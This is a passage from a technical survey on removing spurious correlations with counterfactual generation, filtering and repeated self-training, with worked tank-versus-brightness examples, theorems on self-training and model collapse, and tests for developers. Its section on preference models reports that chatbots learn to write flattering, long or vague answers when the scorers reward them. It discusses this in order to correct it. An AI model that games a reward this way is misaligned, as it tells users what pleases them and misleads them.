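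*DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) combined a large language model with this kind of filter. The language model rewrites phrases in sentence pairs so that the label should change, and a classifier already trained on the task selects which rewrites to keep. Smaller models trained with the selected rewrites did about 6 percentage points better on difficult tests than models trained without them. Of the text systems here, DISCO is the closest to the full loop, but it runs only once and doesn't target the mistakes of the model it is training. The filter may also share that model's biases.

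Filtering doesn't always improve results. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) generated pairs of images and captions, and had people check whether each image matched its caption. Training only on the pairs that passed gave about the same results as training on all of them. The contrast with CFKD's random teacher suggests that some wrong labels do little harm if most are right and the mistakes don't follow a pattern.

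*UNMASK* (2026) uses edits only to confirm cues and retrains the classifier on real comments, which avoids the risk of the classifier learning patterns that the editor introduces.

### Models that score answers

Developers also use classifiers to train other models. A preference model compares or scores answers, and a chatbot then learns to produce answers that score well. If the preference model gives higher scores to long or flattering answers, the chatbot will learn to write them.

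Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined preference models' biases towards length, structured formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Given pairs of answers in which one version had more of one of these features, the models chose that version more than 60% of the time and disagreed with people in about 40% of cases. The researchers then continued training a preference model on generated pairs in which the preferred answer had less of the feature.

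Retraining on filtered counterfactuals reduced the model's average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often the model and people chose the version with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, while performance on RewardBench, a general test of preference models, stayed about the same. The correction was useful but far from complete, and it covered only biases that the researchers had already named.

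*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts with the core features instead. Its system, Crome, uses a language model to identify the qualities that make an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy or relevance. It then generates pairs of answers that differ in one of these qualities and trains the preference model to choose the better one. It also generates pairs that differ mainly in other ways and labels them as ties, so it doesn't need a list of spurious features. Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 percentage points.

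Like the tie training by Moya and colleagues (2026), Crome depends on knowing which answers are equally good. It uses a language model to judge this, and that model could itself rate answers as more accurate because they sound confident.

### Where the outside information entered

All of these systems used information beyond the biased examples and their labels. The table shows what that information was and at which step of the loop each system used it.

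| System | Outside information | Step where it entered |
|---|---|---|
| CFKD with an oracle (Bender and colleagues) | A classifier trained on data without the correlation | Labelling |
| CFKD with a person | Knowledge of what the classes mean | Labelling |
| CFKD with masks | The location of the core feature in each image | Labelling |
| CFKD with DiDAE (Bender and Morik) | A pretrained image model; a judgement about each direction, from a person or from metadata | Generation; labelling |
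| CFKD for rare classes (Hackstein and Bender) | An oracle trained on larger, better-balanced data | Labelling |
| Plausible counterfactuals (Sadiku and colleagues) | A pretrained network; a preference for edits that change few values | Initial training; generation |
| Rewritten reviews (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton) | Workers' understanding of the reviews; the researchers' inspection | Generation and labelling; filtering |
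| *DISCO* | A large language model; a classifier already trained on the task | Generation; filtering |
| *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* | A list of five suspected biases; people's preferences | Generation; labelling |
| Crome | A language model's account of what makes an answer good | Generation and labelling |

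## When repeated self-training removes a bias and when it strengthens it

Without outside information, the classifier has to label the generated photographs itself. Whether that helps depends mostly on which feature it already relies on, and more rounds of training tend to strengthen that reliance.

### One round with two kinds of label

The milder tank data contains pictures of 475 bright tanks, 475 dark forests, 25 dark tanks and 25 bright forests. The developer stops training a classifier on these pictures early, and it relies on brightness. A generator then darkens the 475 bright tank pictures without altering the tanks themselves, and brightens the 475 dark forest pictures. The developer adds these 950 new pictures to the original 1,000 and retrains the classifier.

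If the classifier labels the altered pictures, it will label every darkened tank "forest" and every brightened forest "tank". The labels will all be correct if each picture keeps its original photograph's label instead.

| | Original data | With the classifier's labels | With the original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 1,950 | 1,950 |
| Fit "bright means tank" | 95% | 97.4% | 48.7% |
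| Fit "a tank means tank" | 100% | 51.3% | 100% |
| Dark tanks labelled "tank" | 25 of 25 | 25 of 500 | 500 of 500 |

The harmful round also makes the mistake harder to correct. Before it, all 25 dark tanks were labelled correctly, so longer training could still have corrected the classifier. The round adds 475 dark tanks labelled "forest", which makes the 25 correct labels look like errors. A classifier that fits the new data closely gives a dark tank a 5% probability of "tank", down from 7.6% for the small classifier in the earlier worked example. If each further round adds another 475, the share of correct labels after $n$ rounds is $25/(25+475n)$, or about 0.5% after ten.

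Keeping the original labels works well in the first round but can fail in the second. Suppose the generator now changes the retrained classifier's answers by removing the tank from the 475 bright tank photographs and adding one to the 475 dark forests, and the developer copies the old labels again. The tank rule then fits 67% of the 2,900 photographs and the brightness rule 66%, so the second round has nearly undone the first.

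### Self-training on real photographs

Pseudo-labels can also remove a bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* for a classifier that learns from biased labelled data and then trains on its own predictions for unlabelled data from another domain. In that domain, the spurious feature is unrelated to the label.

In their simplest model, an unlabelled example has a true label $y$, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and two features:

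$$x_1\mid y\sim\mathcal N(\gamma y,\sigma_1^2),\qquad x_2\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma_2).$$

$\mathcal N$ is the bell-shaped normal distribution, with its mean and variance in brackets. For the tanks, $x_1$ would measure how clearly a tank is visible and $x_2$ the brightness. The classifier computes a score $s=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and answers according to its sign. Self-training lowers

$$L(w)=\mathbb E\big[e^{-|s|}\big],$$

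which is small when the classifier is confident, whether or not it is right. Each step is

$$w\leftarrow R\,\frac{w-\eta\nabla L(w)}{\lVert w-\eta\nabla L(w)\rVert},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $R$ is a fixed length for the list of weights. Because the length is fixed, the classifier can't gain confidence by enlarging both weights and has to shift weight from one feature to the other. Chen and colleagues show that this is the same as labelling the data with the current classifier, taking one training step and labelling again.

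Self-training can shrink the weight on a spurious feature even though the loss doesn't refer to that feature. Suppose the tank contributes 2 to a photograph's score, and brightness adds or subtracts 1 equally often. The average loss is $(e^{-3}+e^{-1})/2\approx0.21$. Without brightness it would be $e^{-2}\approx0.14$, so training reduces the brightness weight. Brightness raises the average loss because subtracting 1 from the score increases the loss more than adding 1 decreases it.

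When the tank contributes nothing, the effect reverses and training increases the brightness weight, because the loss is 0.37 with brightness and 1 without it. In this example, the reversal occurs at a tank contribution of about 0.75, so the outcome depends on how many photographs fall above and below that value.

The theorem for this model puts a limit on the starting classifier's error on the unlabelled data. The limit is low, at most about 0.8% by the theorem's formula if both features are equally noisy. Below it, the spurious weight falls to any small value $\epsilon$ in a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$, and the classifier approaches the best one possible for its length. This takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ unlabelled examples.

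A more general version lets the core feature form several clusters. It requires the clusters to be well separated, each with a single peak and no abrupt edges, and the starting classifier to be fairly accurate and make only limited use of the spurious feature. Accuracy alone is not enough, because if most photographs already get extremely confident answers, they have almost no effect on the weights, and a few photographs with scores near zero can increase the spurious weight.

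Self-training improved real networks under looser conditions than the theorem requires. Chen and colleagues trained a network to recognise gender in labelled celebrity portraits where hair colour matched gender perfectly, then continued training on those portraits together with unlabelled ones where it did not. Accuracy on the new portraits rose from 81% to 88%. With handwritten digits whose colour matched the label 95% of the time, accuracy rose from 82% to 91%. When the match was 97%, the starting classifier was only 72% accurate on the new digits, and self-training reduced that to 67%.

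The portraits are consistent with the two-worlds argument. The labelled data fitted gender and hair colour equally well, but the starting classifier already leaned towards gender, and self-training strengthened that tendency. If the goal had been to sort the portraits by hair colour, self-training would have made the same starting classifier worse. Whether a classifier is "fairly accurate" depends on the true labels, which the unlabelled data don't contain.

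The model also assumes that brightness varies smoothly around a middling value, whereas the legend has one sunny day and one cloudy one. Suppose instead that brightness and tanks each take only the values 1 and −1, and that all four groups are equally common. If $a$ is the larger of the two weights and $b$ the smaller, the average loss is

$$\tfrac12\big(e^{-(a+b)}+e^{-(a-b)}\big)=e^{-a}\cosh b.$$

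This falls as $a$ grows and $b$ shrinks, so self-training removes whichever feature starts with less weight. The small tank classifier, with weights of 3 for brightness and 0.5 for the tank, would end up using only brightness.

### When correct neighbours outnumber mistakes

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, give a condition that doesn't depend on bell-shaped features. Two pictures count as neighbours if small alterations, such as cropping, could make them nearly identical. The condition, called expansion, is that any small set of pictures from one class has a considerably larger set of neighbours within that class. In symbols, with $P_i$ the distribution of pictures in class $i$ and $N(V)$ the neighbours of a set $V$,

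$$P_i(N(V))\ge\min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}\quad\text{whenever }P_i(V)\le a.$$

The number $c$ is the ratio of the neighbourhood's size to the size of $V$. If $V$ contains the mislabelled pictures, its correctly labelled neighbours are at least $c-1$ times as common as the mistakes. A classifier that must both fit the pseudo-labels and give neighbours the same label will do best by correcting the mistakes.

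The theorem requires $c$ above 3 and fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in each class to be wrong. If $\mu$ is the share of pictures near the border between two true classes, the retrained classifier's error is at most

$$\frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err(pseudo-labels)}+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu.$$

Suppose dark pictures make up 20% of the unlabelled tanks and bright pictures 20% of the forests, and a brightness classifier mislabels all of them. In the best case $c$ is 5, because the neighbourhood of a fifth of a class can't be larger than the whole class. With $\mu=0$, the bound is then 10%, half the original error. If half of the unlabelled tanks are dark, more than a third of the labels are wrong, so the theorem doesn't apply.

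The photographs of dark tanks also have to be neighbours of the photographs of bright ones. If every photograph was taken in either bright sunshine or deep gloom, the two groups are unconnected, and self-training reinforces the wrong labels in the dark group. Photographs taken at dusk would connect them, as would randomly brightened copies. But a developer who treats a brightened copy as equivalent to the original has already decided that brightness doesn't matter.

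Wei and colleagues used BigGAN to check whether expansion is realistic. They searched the images the generator could produce and found correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified images. The nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away. A generator could therefore help by filling in the steps between dark and bright tanks, if it can produce those images.

Using a varied set of unlabelled data may also have a drawback. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses a strong pretrained student that learns from a weaker teacher's pseudo-labels. With enough of these labels, the student always beats its teacher if exceptions are equally common in the teacher's labelled data and the student's unlabelled data. If the shares differ, the student may not beat its teacher even with unlimited data, and its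 advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference.

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, recommend large and diverse unlabelled data. The difference probably comes from when the labels change. The student in the newer analysis fits one fixed set of labels, so extra exceptions bring extra mistakes. Chen and colleagues relabel after every step, so the labels can improve along with the classifier. For cases where the student fails, the newer paper proposes retraining it on the examples it is most confident about, which gave consistent gains across ten pairs of models. This should work when the student is already less biased than its teacher. But a student that relied on brightness would be most confident about bright tanks and dark forests, so retraining on those examples could strengthen its bias.

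### What changes when the photographs are generated

In all of these results, the unlabelled data add a fact about the world, such as that tanks also appear in the dark. A generator trained on the biased photographs doesn't add that fact, because it reproduces the correlation in those photographs.

Searching for small edits that change the classifier's answer adds another difficulty, because such edits produce pictures just across the classifier's boundary, where it is least confident. For the small tank classifier, lowering the brightness of a tank photograph from 1 to slightly below −1/6 changes the answer to "forest". If the classifier trains on that answer, the update lowers the tank weight about six times as much as it raises the brightness weight. Chen and colleagues' favourable case depends on confident photographs outweighing uncertain ones like this.

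Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, put a general limit on such loops. Let $X$ be the truth about the task and $Z_t$ the model after $t$ rounds. If the model generates all the data for the next round and nothing else enters, then

$$I(X;Z_{t+1})\le I(X;Z_t),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. This is the data processing inequality, which holds because no computation on data can create information about where the data came from. If an outside signal $S$ helps to choose or label the data, the limit becomes

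$$I(X;Z_{t+1})\le I(X;Z_t)+I(X;S\mid Z_t).$$

The last term is what the signal adds beyond the information already in the model. This signal can come from a person, a pretrained generator or a separate filter.

For the extreme tank data, the calculation is short. If the label is equally likely to mean "tank" or "bright", one bit of information is missing. The 1,000 photographs contain none of it, and neither do a million pictures made from them. One dark tank with a reliable label supplies the whole bit. If the label has a 10% chance of being wrong, it supplies

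$$1+0.1\log_2 0.1+0.9\log_2 0.9\approx0.53\text{ bits}.$$

A filter stops being an outside signal if it trains on its own output. Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a language model on its own earlier judgements of whether answers met a user's requirements. The model had no fixed statement of those requirements. Its acceptance rate fell every round until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers stayed the same and each round's criticisms looked reasonable.

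Still, a model may contain information that it doesn't use. The 50 exceptions in the milder tank data already identify the tank rule, and a pretrained network may represent tanks perfectly well while its final layer follows brightness. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that self-training can't create information, but argue that it can make hidden knowledge easier to use. They call this sharpening. A language model writes $N$ answers to a question, scores each one itself and trains on the highest-scoring answer. The simplest score is the probability that the model assigned to the whole answer,

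$$r(y\mid x)=\log\pi(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$. This can help because finding the most probable answer takes a lot of computation, while checking the probability of a given one is easy. With 50 candidates, choosing this way often beat the model's usual word-by-word method across seven models and six tasks. Further training then built some of that gain into the models.

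Sharpening works only if a model produces good answers often enough and scores them higher than bad ones. The small tank classifier meets only the first requirement. It gives a dark tank a 7.6% probability of being "tank", so 50 answers sampled from it would include the right one 98% of the time. But it would pick "forest", which it gives a much higher probability, and training on that choice would strengthen the bias.

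*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that training a language model on its unfiltered answers made it worse on two versions of a coding test, while training it on answers it had checked itself made it better. A language model that can work through a program line by line can find its errors that way, but a classifier that has learned only brightness has no comparable second method.

### Many rounds on synthetic data

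Repeated training can also lose information that the data did contain. Researchers call this model collapse, although they use the term for several different things. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) analyzes the most complete form, in which every output becomes the same, for a simple generator that draws $D$ examples from its predecessor in each round and copies their frequencies. The expected number of rounds before total collapse is proportional to $D\,H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the original data, a measure of how varied they are.

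With two kinds of picture, one kind disappears after roughly $2DH$ rounds on average, where $D$ is the number of pictures used in each round and $H$ is the entropy of the mix in nats. If dark tanks make up 2.5% of the pictures and each round uses 1,000, $H$ is 0.117 and the average is about 234 rounds. The dark tanks are the kind that disappears in 97.5% of cases. A loss this slow supports the paper's argument that total collapse is hardly a present threat. But a realism filter that rejects rare pictures could remove the dark tanks in the first round.

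Real data largely prevent this kind of collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves for linear regression that error grows without limit if each round's synthetic data replace the previous round's, but keeping all earlier data almost surely prevents collapse. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), generators trained on 10% fresh data drifted steadily away from the original, while those trained on 90% stayed stable. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves for a simpler kind of model that any fixed share of real data above zero is eventually enough, although learning slows as the share falls.

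These results don't apply to the harmful round, which kept all 1,000 original photographs and still made the bias worse. Fresh photographs from the same source wouldn't remove the bias either, since they would have the same 95% correlation.

How a model chooses its answers can also affect how quickly a bias grows. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied models whose outputs later return as training data. Biases were more stable when the outputs resembled random samples from the original data. In the milder tank data, 95% of the bright photographs contain tanks. A classifier that uses only brightness and always gives the likelier answer labels all of them "tank", which makes the correlation perfect. If it instead answers "tank" at random 95% of the time, the correlation stays at 95%, though the individual labels are no more accurate.

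Standard measures may miss a change in bias. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), repeated training on synthetic text strengthened language models' demographic associations, while their text prediction improved and their general performance held steady. The effect was stronger and more consistent when the researchers kept updating the same model.

### How good the filter has to be

A filter can turn this decline into an improvement. Feng and colleagues tested how accurate a filter has to be on the eigenvalue task, using filters that kept every correct answer and a set fraction of the wrong ones. Their derived limit on the share of wrong labels rises from 50% with no filter to 100% with a perfect one.

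Without filtering, a network trained on 10 million generated examples, fifty times the generator's original training set, performed worse than the generator. A perfect filter nearly doubled the new network's accuracy. The new network overtook the generator once the limit reached about 65%, where the filter still lets through 54% of the wrong answers. Even a weak filter was therefore enough, but these filters made their mistakes at random, unlike one that shares the classifier's bias.

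More data don't always compensate for a weak filter. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, one imperfect filter gave better results with about 10,000 selected examples than with more. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) prove for linear regression that stricter filtering isn't always better either. For code, *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) held the training method fixed, swapped one filter for another, and attributed the difference in results to the filter's precision, the share of accepted examples that are correct.

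Over many rounds, the filter's own errors become decisive. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a linear model with true weights $\theta^\star$ and a filter that accepts an example only if it roughly agrees with the filter's own belief $\theta_c$. One round can help even if that belief is slightly wrong, because discarding outlying examples reduces random error. With repeated rounds, the model's weights $\hat\theta^k$ approach the filter's belief:

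$$\mathbb E\lVert\hat\theta^k-\theta_c\rVert^2\le\rho^{2k}\,\mathbb E\lVert\hat\theta^0-\theta_c\rVert^2+\text{sampling noise},\qquad 0<\rho<1.$$

The noise disappears if each round uses more accepted examples than the last. A stricter filter speeds up convergence but doesn't change the end point.

For example, suppose the correct value of a weight is 1, the filter's estimate is 0.8, and the model starts at 1.1. If each round moves the weight 30% of the remaining distance to 0.8, the first round gives 1.01, which is close to correct. The third gives 0.90, about as far from 1 as the starting value, and the tenth gives 0.81. A developer who tested only the first round would conclude that the loop works.

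Yi and colleagues also ran this experiment with a discriminator as the filter. They trained a generator of handwritten digits on 500 images, kept the 10% of its output for each digit that the discriminator rated most realistic, and retrained for 40 rounds. On a standard measure of picture quality where lower is better, the best result was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, the pictures deteriorated badly. The strongest discriminator was trained on all 60,000 images, so it added a lot of information that the generator had never received. With discriminators trained on fewer images, quality plateaued early or declined. Yi and colleagues attribute part of the plateau to the discriminator's tendency to reject the kinds of digit that are harder to generate.

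*Spend Wisely* (2025) found that performance in mathematical reasoning similarly rose and then fell when every round used the same number of synthetic examples, even when the data was filtered. Performance usually improved more steadily when the number increased each round. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of such loops, concludes that the quality of the checking limits how much a model can improve, and that a loop passes on bias as efficiently as ability.

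### Mistakes made after deployment

Gwern Branwen is much less worried about collapse, arguing in *Model Collapse Won't Happen* (2022) that people filter what a deployed model produces. They share the good pictures and mock the bad ones, and every post tagged "#dall-e-fail" labels a mistake that the next model can learn from. By the same argument, a classifier's errors in use supply the counterexamples its training data lacked, so no generator is needed.

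Branwen also thinks that systematic errors do little harm, because if a critic can notice that a model always draws hands badly, a later model can learn to detect the flaw and treat those hands as one more style. This is plausible for pictures, which carry visible traces of their origin. It works less well for labels, because an incorrect "forest" label looks the same as a correct one unless the developer records which labels came from a model.

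Somebody also has to notice the mistake, and some mistakes are easier to notice than others. If the classifier reports a tank in a bright forest, people go to look and find nothing, but if it labels a dark photograph of a tank "forest", nobody has a reason to check. Suppose the classifier began with the extreme data and now receives corrections only for bright forests. Its training data would then fit both the rule "label every tank as a tank" and the rule "label only bright tanks as tanks", so it may go on missing every tank in the dark. Checking a random sample of all its answers, as in Christiano's scheme, would avoid this.

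Developers can catch some biases before deployment. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* points out that a heat map of a brightness detector wouldn't focus on the tank, so a researcher would wonder how the network was classifying the picture. In one demonstration, covering the sky in a photograph of a tank didn't affect an image classifier, but covering the tank's treads did. These checks take little effort, but they depend on a person who knows that the treads should matter.

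### Conditions and tests

Repeated self-training is likely to reduce a learned bias only under the conditions below. A developer can test each condition, but nearly every test needs a few labels from someone who knows the task.

- The starting classifier already makes real use of the core feature. A person labels a random sample of the new data, and the developer measures the classifier's accuracy on it. In the digit experiments by Chen and colleagues, 82% was enough and 72% was not. The result of Wei and colleagues requires an error below one third in every class.
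- The new data break the correlation. If the developer suspects brightness, a person can label the 100 darkest and the 100 brightest pictures, which should contain similar numbers of tanks. If the developer has no suspect, classifiers trained to disagree on the new data may reveal one.
- Uncertain examples don't dominate. The developer can plot the classifier's scores on the new data. A large cluster near zero is a warning, especially if the generator makes the smallest edits that change the answer.
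- Mislabelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours. Starting from a few known mistakes, the developer alters each picture in small steps that keep its true label and records whether the classifier's answer becomes right.
- Among the exceptions that survive the filter, right labels outnumber wrong ones. A person labels 100 generated dark tanks and bright forests that the filter has accepted.
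- The teacher and the filter stay fixed. The developer runs both on the same set of examples after every round. If the acceptance rate or the labels change, the standard has drifted.
- Rare groups survive. The developer counts them in the training data after each round. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) offers a way to estimate the risk of losing them over many rounds from measurements of a single round.
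- The loop stops in time. The developer measures accuracy on real, correctly labelled exceptions that never enter training, and returns to the previous classifier when that accuracy falls.
- People check the deployed classifier's answers at random, including the ones that nobody has questioned. If dark tanks make up 2.5% of the photographs, a random 200 will include at least one 99% of the time.
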